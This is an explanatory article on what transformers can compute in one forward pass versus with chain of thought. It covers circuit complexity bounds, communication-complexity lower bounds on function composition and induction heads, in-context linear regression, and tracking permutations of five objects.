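# What transformers can compute without writing out intermediate steps, and whether in-context learning is gradient descent

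## Transformers, chain of thought and learning from examples in the prompt

A transformer is a neural network that converts a sequence of symbols into a sequence of vectors, passes the vectors through a stack of layers and computes its output from the last layer's vectors. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the design in 2017, and nearly every large language model today uses it. These models produce text one piece at a time. They can answer a question immediately or write out intermediate steps first. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought (CoT).

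Two lines of research examine what a transformer computes before it answers. The first uses complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, to study which problems a transformer cannot solve when it must answer at once, and how much writing out intermediate steps helps. The second concerns in-context learning (ICL), the ability to perform a task from a few examples in the prompt without any change to the model's weights. Researchers want to identify the algorithm behind ICL, and a popular candidate is gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. Both lines depend on how many operations the network can carry out one after another.

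### One forward pass

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, though theorists usually treat single characters as tokens. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes a transformer whose input layer maps each of the n tokens to a vector of d numbers. This vector is the sum of an embedding, which depends on the token, and a positional encoding, which depends only on the token's place in the sequence. Each later layer takes in n vectors and returns n vectors. Within the layer, attention moves information between positions, and then a small feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their result to the vector they received.

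Attention works with three vectors per position. From the incoming vector xᵢ the layer computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, each by multiplying xᵢ with its own matrix of trained weights. It then scores every position j against position i, turns the scores into weights, and sums the values:

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √m

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ)

yᵢ = O Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here m is the length of the key vectors and O is another trained matrix. The middle line is the softmax function, which makes the weights positive and makes them add up to one. With two positions and scores of 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Doubling the scores to 4 and 0 changes the weights to 0.98 and 0.02, so scaling up the scores concentrates attention on fewer positions. A layer usually runs several of these mechanisms, called heads, in parallel and adds their outputs.

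Linear attention leaves the softmax out and uses the scores themselves as weights. In the example above the weights would be 2 and 0, then 4 and 0. Ignoring the constant √m, the sum can then be regrouped:

Σⱼ (qᵢ · kⱼ) vⱼ = (Σⱼ vⱼ kⱼᵀ) qᵢ

The bracket on the right is a matrix that does not depend on the query, and the output is that matrix times the query. This is why linear attention permits exact formulas, while softmax attention mostly permits only approximations. But a theorem about linear attention may not hold for the models people use. Complexity theorists use a different simplification called hard attention, which gives weight only to the position or positions with the highest score.

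Language models also apply a causal mask, which lets position i draw only on positions 1 to i. The layer sets the score sᵢⱼ to minus infinity whenever j comes after i, which makes the weight zero. A transformer with the mask is called a decoder, and one without it is called an encoder. Many of the theorems concern encoders that accept or reject an input string. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that in this setting encoders are provably stronger than decoders that write no intermediate tokens.

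A transformer's depth is its number of layers, L. In the lower bounds, its width is the number of heads times the embedding dimension d times the number of bits p used to store each value. Width measures roughly how many bits a position can collect from all the others in one layer. A small model with 8 heads, 256 dimensions and 32-bit numbers has a width of 65,536.

The theorems change with the numerical precision they assume. Unlimited precision is unrealistic, since a single fraction with enough digits could store the whole input. With a fixed number of bits, a position that spreads its attention evenly over n others gives each a weight of 1/n, which rounds down to zero when the input is long enough. Most theorists therefore let the precision p grow in proportion to log n. For a context of 256,000 tokens, the base-2 logarithm is about 18, so the assumption is modest, and it gives the network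 enough bits to record a position in the input.

A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, and it yields one output token. Each layer computes all n positions from the vectors that the previous layer produced, so parallel hardware can process the positions at the same time. The layers must run in order because each needs the previous layer's output. A 12-layer model therefore works in 12 stages whether the prompt has ten tokens or a hundred thousand. A longer prompt only adds work within each stage, where the number of attention scores grows with the square of n.

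### What a written token changes

Chain of thought gets around this limit by running the network again. Write F(w) for the token that the model produces from a string w. The model appends that token to w and processes the longer string, so that the sequence of contexts is

w, then w·F(w), then w·F(w)·F(w·F(w)),

and so on, where the dot joins strings together. A 12-layer model that writes 100 intermediate tokens and then answers has made 101 passes, and up to 1,212 stages can follow one another.

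Writing out intermediate steps helps because a result written as a token enters at the bottom layer, so all L layers can process it. Under the causal mask, a new token doesn't change the vectors at earlier positions. The new position can attend to those vectors, but each layer can use only the vectors from the layer below, so the third layer uses second-layer vectors and the fourth uses third-layer vectors. If a result first appears in the top layer's output, no layer can use it until the model writes it as a token. Each pass produces only one symbol from a finite vocabulary, so a large intermediate result takes many tokens to write down.

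Two variants help separate the effects. Filler tokens, which theorists call padding, are tokens without content, such as a row of dots, placed before the answer. They add positions and therefore parallel work, but because their content is known in advance, they return no result to the bottom layer. A looped transformer applies the same layers repeatedly before it answers. This adds stages without writing anything, and each round passes on the full vectors instead of a single symbol.

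### Circuits and the chain of classes

Theorists compare transformers with circuits to work out which problems a fixed number of stages can't solve. A circuit is a loop-free network of logic gates that takes n bits and returns one bit. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. What a circuit can compute depends on the kind of gates it uses as well as its depth. An AND gate that accepts any number of inputs can check whether 1,024 bits are all 1 in one step, while a tree of two-input AND gates needs ten levels.

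The stage count above treated a sum over all n positions as a single operation. This is justified because a few levels of majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1, can add n numbers of moderate precision. Replacing each layer of a transformer with a small circuit of these gates and joining the circuits gives a circuit of constant depth, because the number of layers, L, is constant. Under the precision assumption above, transformers that answer without writing out intermediate steps are therefore in the class TC0.

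Five classes form the usual scale. In the table, "polynomial" means bounded by some fixed power of n.

| Class | What it allows | A problem inside it |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, with NOT gates and with AND and OR gates of any number of inputs | Adding two integers |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates | Sorting; multiplying two integers |
| NC1 | Circuits whose depth grows with log n, with two-input gates | Evaluating a Boolean formula |
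| L (logarithmic space) | A step-by-step machine whose working memory grows with log n | Deciding whether an undirected graph is connected |
| P | A step-by-step machine that runs for polynomial time | Deciding whether a given context-free grammar generates a given string |

Each class contains the one before it. A logarithmic-depth tree of two-input gates can compute the majority function, so replacing each gate in a constant number of majority layers with such a tree still gives logarithmic depth, and TC0 lies inside NC1. A machine can evaluate a logarithmic-depth circuit branch by branch, storing only its current path, which takes about log n bits, so NC1 lies inside L. A machine with that little memory has only polynomially many configurations and would loop forever if it repeated one. If it halts, it therefore does so in polynomial time, so L lies inside P.

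Mathematicians have proved that one of the four containments is strict, since majority is in TC0 but not in AC0. No one has proved that the other three are strict. In August 2026 Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed whether TC0 equals P as an open question. If the two are equal, all the classes between them are equal too. Most complexity theorists believe that all the classes differ.

Nearly every impossibility result for transformers that answer without intermediate steps depends on this condition. The usual argument uses a complete problem, one to which every other problem in its class reduces. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) gives Boolean formula evaluation as an example for NC1. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no TC0 circuit family can evaluate formulas, and neither can any transformer of constant depth. The survey also names an unconditional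 exception, the permanent of a matrix, which provably lies outside TC0. But nobody knows a polynomial-time method for computing the permanent, so this result doesn't separate TC0 from P.

Some long-held beliefs in complexity theory may be wrong. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each claimed that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, on which hundreds of studies rely. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reported that the researchers who proposed the hypothesis were helping to organise a review. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* describes another claim that has not been peer reviewed, a proof that circuits which check a list for duplicates need slightly more than linear size. That proof would not change the chain, because a constant-depth circuit of polynomial size can already find duplicates by comparing every pair of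 entries.

For the comparison to be fair, the circuits must meet a technical condition called uniformity. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem takes a family of circuits, one for each input length. If nothing links the circuits, someone could build the answers into each one by hand, and the family could then solve even some problems that no computer program can. Uniformity rules this out by requiring that a simple procedure generate the circuit for any length.

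All of these results concern inputs of unlimited length, while every real model has a maximum. Strobl and colleagues defend this approach on the grounds that a fixed maximum would make every problem finite, which would remove most of the distinctions between classes, and that context windows keep growing. They add that some of the theoretical findings seem to matter already for short strings. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but a theorem about growth still doesn't predict what a particular model will do at a particular length. A model with many layers may handle every input it is ever given, even though the theorem applies to it.

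### Expressible and learnable

The theorems are about which functions a transformer can express. A function is expressible if some setting of the weights computes it, and learnable if training finds such a setting. Every learnable function is therefore expressible, but training may never find the weights for an expressible function. Proofs of expressibility usually specify the weights by hand, and some let the weights vary with the input length, which would mean training a separate model for each length.

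Experimental results call for the same caution. When a trained model fails at a task, its architecture may be unable to express the function, or training may have failed to find it. A model that solves every instance up to length 50 may have learned a general method or one that fails at length 60.

### Regression as a test of in-context learning

In-context learning is easy to demonstrate. Given "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", a language model continues with "dog". But it is hard to tell whether the model learned anything new from the examples, because its training data included a lot of French and the examples may only have indicated which known task to perform. To avoid this problem, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained transformers from scratch on a task in which every prompt poses a new problem.

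Each prompt in their main experiment hides a vector w of 20 numbers, drawn at random from a normal distribution. The prompt consists of pairs (x, y), where x is a random vector of 20 numbers and y = w·x, followed by a query x without its y:

x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, xₖ, yₖ, x_query

The model must output w·x_query. Each prompt has a different w, so storing a particular w in the weights would not help, but the model can learn to estimate w from the examples. The inputs are vectors of real numbers, not text, and the training objective is the squared error of the prediction, averaged over every position in the prompt where a y comes next. One forward pass produces all these predictions, because the causal mask prevents each position from using anything that comes after it.

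The model had 12 layers, 8 heads, 256 dimensions and about 9.5 million parameters. After training, its error fell almost as fast as that of the best possible method as examples were added to the prompt. With 20 examples, enough to determine the 20 unknowns exactly, its squared error divided by the number of unknowns was 0.02, while the best method's was zero. With 40 examples, the model's was 0.0006. Garg and colleagues also checked whether the model could have done this by memorizing vectors from training. It had seen some 32 million vectors w, but using the closest of them to a new w would have given an error of about 0.2. A model trained on only 10,000 distinct vectors did about equally well, although using the closest of those would have given an error near 0.5.

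So the network computes something close to a regression. To ask which regression algorithm it runs, one needs the candidates in symbols. Let v be an estimate of the hidden w. Its squared error on the k examples is

E(v) = ½ Σᵢ (v·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Gradient descent (GD) starts from some estimate, often zero, and repeatedly moves it a small way in the direction that lowers E fastest. One step with step size η is

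v_new = v − η Σᵢ (v·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

Least squares goes straight to the minimum. If X is the matrix whose rows are the inputs and y is the column of outputs, then

v = (XᵀX)⁻¹ Xᵀy

With fewer examples than dimensions the inverse does not exist and many vectors fit perfectly; the convention is then to take the shortest. Ridge regression adds a penalty, λ/2 times the squared length of v, to the error, and its solution is

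v = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where I is the identity matrix. The penalty pulls the estimate towards zero, which helps when the outputs contain noise. The prompts above contain none, so plain least squares is optimal for them.

The examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) fit y = vx exactly when v = 2. Least squares gives v = 10/5 = 2 in one calculation, and ridge regression with λ = 1 gives 10/6, about 1.67. Gradient descent from zero with η = 0.1 gives 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. Each step halves the remaining error and must wait for the previous one to finish.

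A single gradient step from zero gives v = η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, which is the average of the products yᵢxᵢ when η = 1/k. Garg and colleagues used this average as a baseline, and the transformer did far better, so its 12 layers compute more than one plain gradient step of that size. After such a step, the prediction is η Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x_query), a sum of values weighted by dot products. Linear attention computes a sum of the same form, and the gradient-descent hypothesis starts from this resemblance.

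### Where the two questions meet

An iterative algorithm runs its steps in sequence, and a model that answers without writing out intermediate steps has only its L layers in which to run them. If each layer carried out one gradient step, a 12-layer network would stop after 12 steps. Whether 12 steps are enough depends on the data. With many unknowns, the error shrinks quickly in directions where the inputs vary a lot and slowly where they vary little. Suppose the sum of squares of the inputs is 100 times larger along one direction than along another. A step size that removes all the error in the first direction in one step leaves 99 per cent of it in the second, and 89 per cent remains there after 12 steps.

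Other algorithms make more progress per step. Preconditioned gradient descent replaces the number η with a matrix that rescales the step in each direction. Newton iteration approximates the inverse in the least-squares formula. It replaces the current guess M for the inverse of A = XᵀX with 2M − MAM, which squares the relative error each time. In the same example, starting from the same 99 per cent, 12 rounds would leave a negligible error. Experimenters can use this difference as a test, because a transformer that answers accurately on such data after a dozen layers is unlikely to be running one plain gradient step per layer.

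With the number of unknowns fixed at 20, TC0 circuits can solve least squares, because it takes only some sums over the examples followed by a fixed amount of arithmetic. The circuit classes therefore do not settle the matter. But a real network may have too few layers for the number of steps that a given algorithm takes. Chain of thought also loosens this limit, since a model allowed to write down its estimate after each step, read it back and continue could take as many steps as it had room to write.

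## Following a chain of lookups: composing functions

Suppose a prompt lists each pupil's teacher, then each teacher's mother, and ends with the question "Who is the mother of the teacher of Ann?" The first list contains "the teacher of Ann is Carol" and the second contains "the mother of Carol is Ruth", so the answer is Ruth. Finding it takes two lookups, and the second can't start until the first has found Carol. Mathematicians call this composing two functions. If g(x) is the teacher of x and f(x) is the mother of x, the question asks for f(g(Ann)).

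One attention layer can do a single lookup if each fact occupies one position. The query at the position of Ann's name encodes "Ann", the key at each fact encodes a pupil, and the value encodes that pupil's teacher. If the scores are large enough, the softmax puts nearly all its weight on the matching fact. The second lookup would need a query that encodes "Carol". But a layer computes its queries from its input vectors, and the one at Ann's position does not yet depend on Carol.

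This makes it plausible that one layer is too few but does not prove it, because the layer might gather enough of the second list at once for the feed-forward network to then pick out the answer.

### Counting the bits

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) ruled this out in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* with an argument from communication complexity, which studies how many bits people must exchange to solve a problem when each holds only part of it.

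The argument involves three people. Faye has the list of mothers, f. Grace has the list of teachers, g. Xavier has the name Ann, which the other two also know. Faye and Grace can't talk to each other, but both can send messages to Xavier, who must give the answer. Grace may send as much as she likes. The question is how many bits Faye must send.

Grace's best message is "Carol". Faye doesn't know who Ann's teacher is, so her message has to work for any name Grace might send. With n names there are nⁿ possible lists of mothers, and a message of B bits can distinguish at most 2ᴮ of them. If B is less than n log₂ n, Faye must send the same message for at least two lists. Those lists differ for at least one name, and if Grace sends that name, Xavier can't tell which answer is right. With 4 names there are 256 lists, so Faye needs 8 bits. With 1,000 names she needs almost 10,000 bits.

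Now suppose that one attention layer could answer every question of this kind. At the position of Ann's name, each head returns a weighted average, which splits into parts according to who supplied the tokens:

y = (F + G + X) / (F′ + G′ + X′)

F is the sum over Faye's tokens of exp(score) times the value, and F′ is the sum of exp(score) alone. The other letters stand for the same sums over Grace's and Xavier's tokens. Faye can compute F and F′ by herself, because the scores depend only on her own tokens and on the query vector for Ann, which everyone knows. F consists of d numbers and F′ is one number, each with p bits, so for H heads she sends H(d + 1)p bits. Xavier adds up the parts, divides, and runs the rest of the layer to get the answer. The three people would then have solved their problem with H(d + 1)p bits from Faye, which is impossible when

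H(d + 1)p < n log n

The proof makes no assumption about the weights or the network that processes the heads' output. It relies only on each head compressing Faye's whole list into d + 1 numbers before anyone knows which entry Xavier needs. The list of teachers hardly matters, since the proof does not limit the length of Grace's message. Peng and colleagues point out that the same reasoning rules out even a single lookup if the prompt lists birthplaces, ends with "where was Einstein born?" and requires the answer at the last token. In a single layer, the final question mark has the same query vector whoever the question is about.

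### At what size the limit takes effect

For the small model in the earlier example, H(d + 1)p is 65,792. n log n exceeds this at about 5,300 names.

Large models usually divide the embedding among the heads, so d is smaller than the full embedding dimension. In GPT-3, released in 2020, each layer has 96 heads that return 128 numbers each. At 16 bits per number, Faye's message would be 198,144 bits long, and the limit would take effect at about 14,350 names. Two lists of that length would take up about 200,000 tokens at seven tokens per fact, but GPT-3 accepted only 2,048. So even if GPT-3 had had only one layer, the theorem would not have ruled out any problem that fit in its prompt. Some current models accept prompts of 200,000 tokens, but they too have many layers.

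Beyond the limit, the layer must get some questions wrong, though not necessarily all of them. If R is the shortfall, n log n − H(d + 1)p, Peng and colleagues show that the layer answers wrongly with a probability of at least R/(3n log n) over random lists and questions. For a layer of GPT-3's size and 20,000 names, this lower bound is about 10 per cent, and it never exceeds one third, however long the lists are. The randomness matters because if everyone in the list had the same mother, Faye could describe the list in a few bits.

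In another respect, the bound overestimates what a transformer can do. Faye can encode her list however she likes, but a real head can send only weighted sums, which are a poor way to pack n separate entries. A real layer may therefore fail on much shorter lists. The researchers suspect that models with several layers have the same weakness, but their argument covers only one layer. With two layers, the first can bring the name Carol to Ann's position, and the second can then look up Carol's mother.

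### Induction heads

Researchers found another mechanism that takes two layers, the induction head, in trained language models. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the induction head predicts B. In the formal version of this task, each position must output the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of its own token. For example, in the string baebcabebdea, the last letter is a and the previous a was followed by b, so the correct output at the last position is b.

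A single layer needs a width that grows in proportion to the input length n to do this, even with an alphabet of three symbols. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, gave a short proof with two people. Alice holds k bits, f₁ to f_k. Bob holds an index i and wants to know fᵢ, but only Alice may send a message. Since she doesn't know i, she has to send at least k bits. Together they write the string

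e₁ f₁ e₂ f₂ … e_k f_k ?

in which Bob sets eᵢ to "?" and every other e to 0. The final "?" last occurred just before fᵢ, so an induction head would output exactly the bit that Bob wants. As in the earlier argument, Alice can summarise her tokens for each head in a few numbers, and the length of her message is proportional to the layer's width. The width must therefore grow at least in proportion to k.

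This task needs only one lookup, and the layer fails for a different reason. The bit fᵢ and its label eᵢ are in different positions, so the score between the final "?" and fᵢ can't take the label into account. Two layers solve the problem easily. In the first, every position copies the token before it, so the position of fᵢ holds both the label and the bit. In the second, the last position attends to the position whose label matches its own token. One head per layer and a fixed embedding dimension are enough, with a precision that grows as log n. Ignoring constant factors, a width of about 20 is enough for a million tokens, instead of a width of a million. Training seems to follow the same pattern. Sanford and colleagues cite experiments by Alberto Bietti and colleagues, who had difficulty training one-layer transformers on this task but succeeded with two layers.

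According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a single layer also can't recognise correctly nested brackets unless its size grows with the input. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that two layers are still enough for induction heads that match the last several tokens instead of just one.

### Longer chains

If two lookups take two layers, a longer chain might take one layer per lookup. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved this for decoders on one version of the task. A decoder with L layers fails at what they call L-step composition unless its width grows as some power of the prompt length n, while with L + 1 layers, a width that grows as a power of log n is enough. The proof of this limit does not depend on any unproved assumption about complexity classes.

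In their version, every lookup after the first also needs a piece of the question. The chain starts from a value i₀ and continues through tables z₁, z₂ and so on:

i₁ = z₁(i₀), i₂ = z₂(w₁, i₁), i₃ = z₃(w₂, i₂), …, i_L

An everyday equivalent is to find Ann's teacher, then the teacher's mother or father, then that parent's employer in 1990 or 2000, where the question specifies which parent and which year. The prompt gives the tables in reverse order, starting with z_L, by far the longest. The starting value comes after the tables, and the choices w₁, w₂ and so on come last.

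For the proof, Chen and colleagues imagine people standing in a line, each holding one part of the prompt, in order. Each layer corresponds to one round of messages. Because of the causal mask, a person can keep information only from people earlier in the line. Earlier people reply to requests from later people but then forget the requests, just as a query from a later position leaves no trace at an earlier one. Chen and colleagues show by induction that after each round, the people further along the line still can't tell apart many versions of the remaining tables. In the next round, their requests are the same for all these versions, so they can't ask specifically for the entry they need. After L rounds, the last person still can't distinguish between two versions of z_L that lead to different answers.

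With one more layer, the last position can do one lookup per layer, using a single head each time. The construction makes the matching entry's score exceed every other score by at least log² n, so the wrong entries have negligible total weight after the softmax. A one-layer model can also compose the functions by using a chain of thought. In the example of Ann, it could write "Carol" and then look up Carol's mother in its next pass.

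The result has less practical meaning than the one-layer bound of Peng and colleagues. The proof requires the width to be at most n raised to the power 2⁻⁴ᴸ, which is n^(1/16) for one layer and n^(1/256) for two. For the theorem to apply at a width of 65,536, the prompt would need at least about 10⁷⁷ tokens with one layer and 10¹²³³ with two, far more than any real prompt could have. The theorem also doesn't settle whether TC0 equals NC1, because a transformer with L + 1 layers can solve the task, so the task is in TC0.

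### Following k hops in about log k layers

This seems at first to conflict with an earlier theorem. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a repeated form of the induction-head task, in which each lookup starts from the token found by the previous one. In baebcabebdea, the first hop goes from the final a to the b in seventh place, because that b follows the previous a. The second hop goes from there to the c in fifth place, because that c follows the previous b. They proved that a decoder can follow k hops with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, one head per layer and a fixed embedding dimension, so 11 layers are enough for 1,000 hops.

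The method doubles the number of hops with each layer after the second, and it relies on all positions working in parallel. After two layers, every position holds a pointer to the place one hop away. In the third layer, each position reads the pointer stored at that place, which gives it the place two hops away. The fourth layer extends this to four hops and the fifth to eight.

A decoder can't use this shortcut on the task of Chen and colleagues, because the question comes at the end of the prompt. In the k-hop task, each pointer depends only on earlier text, so a position in the middle of the prompt can already find its pointer. In Chen and colleagues' task, every lookup from the second onwards needs one of the choices w₁, w₂ and so on. These come at the end, and the mask stops positions in the tables from attending to them. The model therefore can't work out, at an entry in z₁, which entry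 of z₂ it should point to. Only the last position can follow the chain, one step per layer.

An encoder has no mask, so doubling works again. The encoder copies the choices to every position in its first layer and finishes in at most 2 log₂ L + 1 layers. Moving the question to the front of the prompt should help a decoder in the same way. The order of the facts matters even in the example of Ann. If the mothers are listed first, the position that names Carol as Ann's teacher can look up Carol's mother before the question arrives. If the teachers are listed first, the mask blocks that lookup because the list of mothers comes later.

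The mask also explains why Chen and colleagues could prove their bound without relying on a conjecture. They show that encoders, which lack this mask, can efficiently simulate certain constant-depth circuits. A comparable bound for encoders would therefore imply new lower bounds for those circuits, which complexity theorists have not been able to prove.

Transformers can also learn doubling from training, at least on a small scale. Sanford and colleagues trained decoders with 2 to 6 layers and between 500,000 and 5 million parameters on strings of 100 tokens from a four-letter alphabet, with k between 0 and 16. Four layers did well up to 4 hops, five up to 8 and six up to 16, as the formula predicts. The models' attention patterns also closely matched the intermediate pointers of the construction. This is better evidence that the models learned doubling than accuracy alone, since a model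 could reach the same accuracy with a different method.

Whether a decoder could use even fewer layers depends on a conjecture about networks of computers. Sanford and colleagues showed that a layer of attention can roughly simulate a round of messages between many machines with little memory, and vice versa. Computer scientists believe that such machines need on the order of log N rounds to tell one ring of N nodes from two rings of N/2 nodes. If they are right, a decoder that is narrow relative to k needs on the order of log k layers to follow k hops.

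Writing out steps doesn't give a one-layer decoder the same shortcut. It must write at least k tokens to follow k hops, unless its width grows at least in proportion to N/k⁶, where N is the prompt length. Peng and colleagues had already shown that for long enough chains, the number of written tokens must grow at least as fast as the square root of n/(Hdp), which is a weaker bound. If we ignore the width condition, following 1,000 hops takes either 11 layers in one pass or about 1,000 passes through a single layer.

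Linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary of the prompt, also loses this advantage. A model built from it needs k layers for k hops unless its width satisfies a similar condition. But these conditions are weak for real prompts. With 10 hops, k⁶ is a million, so the bounds start to matter only for prompts well over a million tokens long.

### Trees and graphs

Many questions branch into several lookups whose results must be combined. To find out which US state's highest mountain has the lowest elevation, for example, one has to look up fifty mountains and compare them. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna, 2025) defines a class of such problems, called compositional reasoning questions. Each is a tree whose nodes carry vectors. A leaf's answer is its own vector. Any other node's answer is whichever of its children's answers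 has the largest dot product with the node's vector, and the root's answer is the answer to the whole question. Boolean formulas are a special case.

A transformer with L − 1 layers can answer all such questions on trees of depth up to L. It works up from the bottom of the tree, and each layer answers all the sub-questions on one level at once. No fixed number of layers is enough for all trees if TC0 and NC1 differ. A shallow model can instead use chain of thought. For a tree with n nodes, a number of tokens proportional to n is enough, but a number proportional to log n is too few. A balanced binary tree with a million nodes therefore takes about 20 layers in a single pass, or on the order of a million written tokens with a shallow model. The deep model is much faster on parallel hardware, but it needs more layers for deeper trees, while the shallow one can handle larger trees by writing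 more tokens.

Yehudai and colleagues make the task easier by including each node's depth and an identifier of its parent in its positional encoding, so the transformer doesn't have to work out the structure of the tree from the text. They compare their result with earlier work on arithmetic expressions, where brackets indicate the structure and the written solution takes on the order of n² tokens instead of n.

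In a graph, several routes may lead to the same place and others may lead nowhere. Doubling still helps when the graph is undirected. Sanford and colleagues showed that a transformer can identify the connected parts of a graph with a number of layers proportional to log D, where D is the largest distance between two nodes in the same part, although the width must grow as a small power of the graph's size. Directed graphs seem harder. Peng and colleagues note that no fixed number of layers can decide whether one node is reachable from another in every directed graph, assuming that machines with logarithmic memory can solve more problems when they are allowed to guess, as most complexity theorists believe.

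A model that writes out its search needs to find only the next move in each pass. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, studied a transformer that writes down each node it visits in a depth-first search, which moves to an unvisited neighbour whenever it can and steps back when it reaches a dead end. On a graph with N nodes and on the order of N² edges, a single layer needs a width proportional to N² to find the next node, even when only one edge leads out of the current node. The proof adapts the argument about Alice and Bob. As before, adding a second layer helps, because the first can copy the start of each edge to the position of its end. A width proportional to N log N is then enough for the full search. That is close to the minimum, because the model must distinguish between 2ᴺ possible sets of visited nodes. For 1,000 nodes, ignoring constant factors,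 the width is a million with one layer and 10,000 with two.

Further layers let the model look ahead before it chooses a branch. With k ≥ 3 layers, it can check what lies within 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, which is 2 steps with three layers, 5 with five and 129 with ten. Ma and Sojoudi caution that this doesn't guarantee a shorter search in the worst case. They also prove that training can find the two-layer solution and that the trained model works on graphs it has not seen. The proof assumes an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and training examples chosen so that no node's label has a special role, which ordinary text does not provide.

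## Tracking a shuffle of five objects: the limit of constant depth

Five cups, A to E, stand in a row. Someone swaps the cups in places 1 and 3, then those in places 3 and 5, then those in places 4 and 2. The row changes from ABCDE to CBADE, then to CBEDA and finally to CDEBA, so cup A ends up in fifth place. Finding a cup is again a chain of lookups, but here every swap adds a lookup, so the chain is as long as the prompt.

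A person would remember the current order of the objects and update it after each swap. Five objects have only 120 possible orders, so this takes 7 bits of memory. A recurrent neural network, which reads its input in order and updates a fixed-size memory after each token, can do the same with one layer. A transformer that answers without writing out intermediate steps has no such running memory.

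Theorists usually let each item in the list be any rearrangement, or permutation, of the five objects instead of a single swap. This changes little, because any permutation of five objects can be made with at most four swaps. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) found the same problem inside several familiar tasks, such as evaluating code that swaps the values of variables and following objects that people trade in a story. They also found it in chess, by translating each permutation into a fixed series of moves that rearranges a rook and four queens. Their chess proof requires a notation that records only the square a piece leaves and the square it enters. Standard notation also names the piece, which may make the task easier.

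A circuit can combine the permutations in parallel. Two neighbouring permutations combine into one, so the circuit can combine the first with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, then repeat this with the results. Ten rounds reduce 1,000 permutations to one. Each combination has only 14 bits of input and needs only a small circuit of fixed depth, so the whole problem is in NC1.

### Turning logic gates into shuffles

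In 1986 David Barrington proved that tracking the shuffle is also as hard as any other problem in NC1. His proof rewrites any circuit of logarithmic depth as a list of permutations. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (2024) gives the formal statement that deciding whether a sequence of permutations of five objects restores the original order is complete for NC1.

Barrington represented truth values as shuffles. "False" leaves every cup in place, and "true" moves all five cups in a cycle. For each input bit the circuit reads, the list includes a fixed cycle if the bit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. A NOT gate appends the reverse of the cycle, which turns "true" into no movement and "false" into the reversed cycle.

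For an AND gate, suppose the cycle σ represents "true" for one input and the cycle τ represents "true" for the other. The list then contains

σ, τ, σ reversed, τ reversed

If the first input is false, both σ moves drop out, and τ and its reversal cancel. If the second is false, the σ moves cancel instead. If both are true, all four moves remain, and they need not cancel because the order of shuffles matters. Let σ move the cups from place 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1, and let τ move them from 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 1. The cup in place 1 then goes to 2, back to 1, to 5 and finally to 3. Together, the four moves send 1 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 4 and 4 to 1. This is another cycle of all five cups, so after the places are relabelled it can represent "true" at the next gate.

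An OR gate can be built from AND and NOT gates. Each AND gate uses the lists for both its inputs twice, so every level of the circuit makes the list up to four times longer. A circuit of depth log₂ n becomes a list of about n² permutations, which is still polynomial in n. For a depth of 10, the list has about a million permutations.

### Why fewer objects are easier

The AND gate works only if the four moves don't cancel. With a light switch they always cancel, because the order of the flips doesn't matter. With three objects, the four moves can leave a rotation of all three, but a second AND gate would have to combine two such rotations, and those always cancel. The construction therefore works for only one level with three objects. It works for two levels with four objects, and for any number of levels with five or more. A group is a set of moves that can be combined and undone, and mathematicians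 call it solvable if repeating the four-move trick eventually leaves no movement.

Three objects can also be tracked directly, by splitting the task between two simple machines, as *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) does. Every permutation of three objects is a rotation by zero, one or two places, with or without a swap. One machine records whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even. The other keeps a running total of the rotations, adding each one if that number is even and subtracting it if it is odd. Both tasks amount to counting, which circuits with majority gates can do for every position at once.

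The number of possible arrangements doesn't determine how hard they are to track. The smallest group that is not solvable, A₅, contains the 60 permutations of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. *On the Expressiveness and Length Generalization of Selective State-Space Models* (2024) generates all 60 from two moves. One swaps the first two objects with each other and the next two with each other, and the other shifts every object by one place. A clock that counts minutes also has 60 states, but tracking it only requires addition.

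### A layer as a circuit of fixed depth

The introduction outlined why a transformer that answers without writing out intermediate steps stays within TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved this in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* for transformers that store every value in at most c log n bits, where c is a constant.

The first building block is a lookup table. A function of c log₂ n bits has only nᶜ possible inputs, so a circuit can include one AND gate for each possible input and one OR gate for each output bit. Counting the NOT gates, the circuit has depth 3. For 20 bits, the table has about a million rows. The second building block is a circuit of majority gates that adds n numbers, with a depth D that does not depend on n.

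A layer then becomes a stack of five circuits:

| Step | Depth |
|---|---|
| Compute the attention scores for every pair of positions | 3 |
| Add up the scores, to normalise them | D |
| Multiply each value by its normalised weight | 3 |
| Add up the weighted values | D |
| Apply the feed-forward network | 3 |

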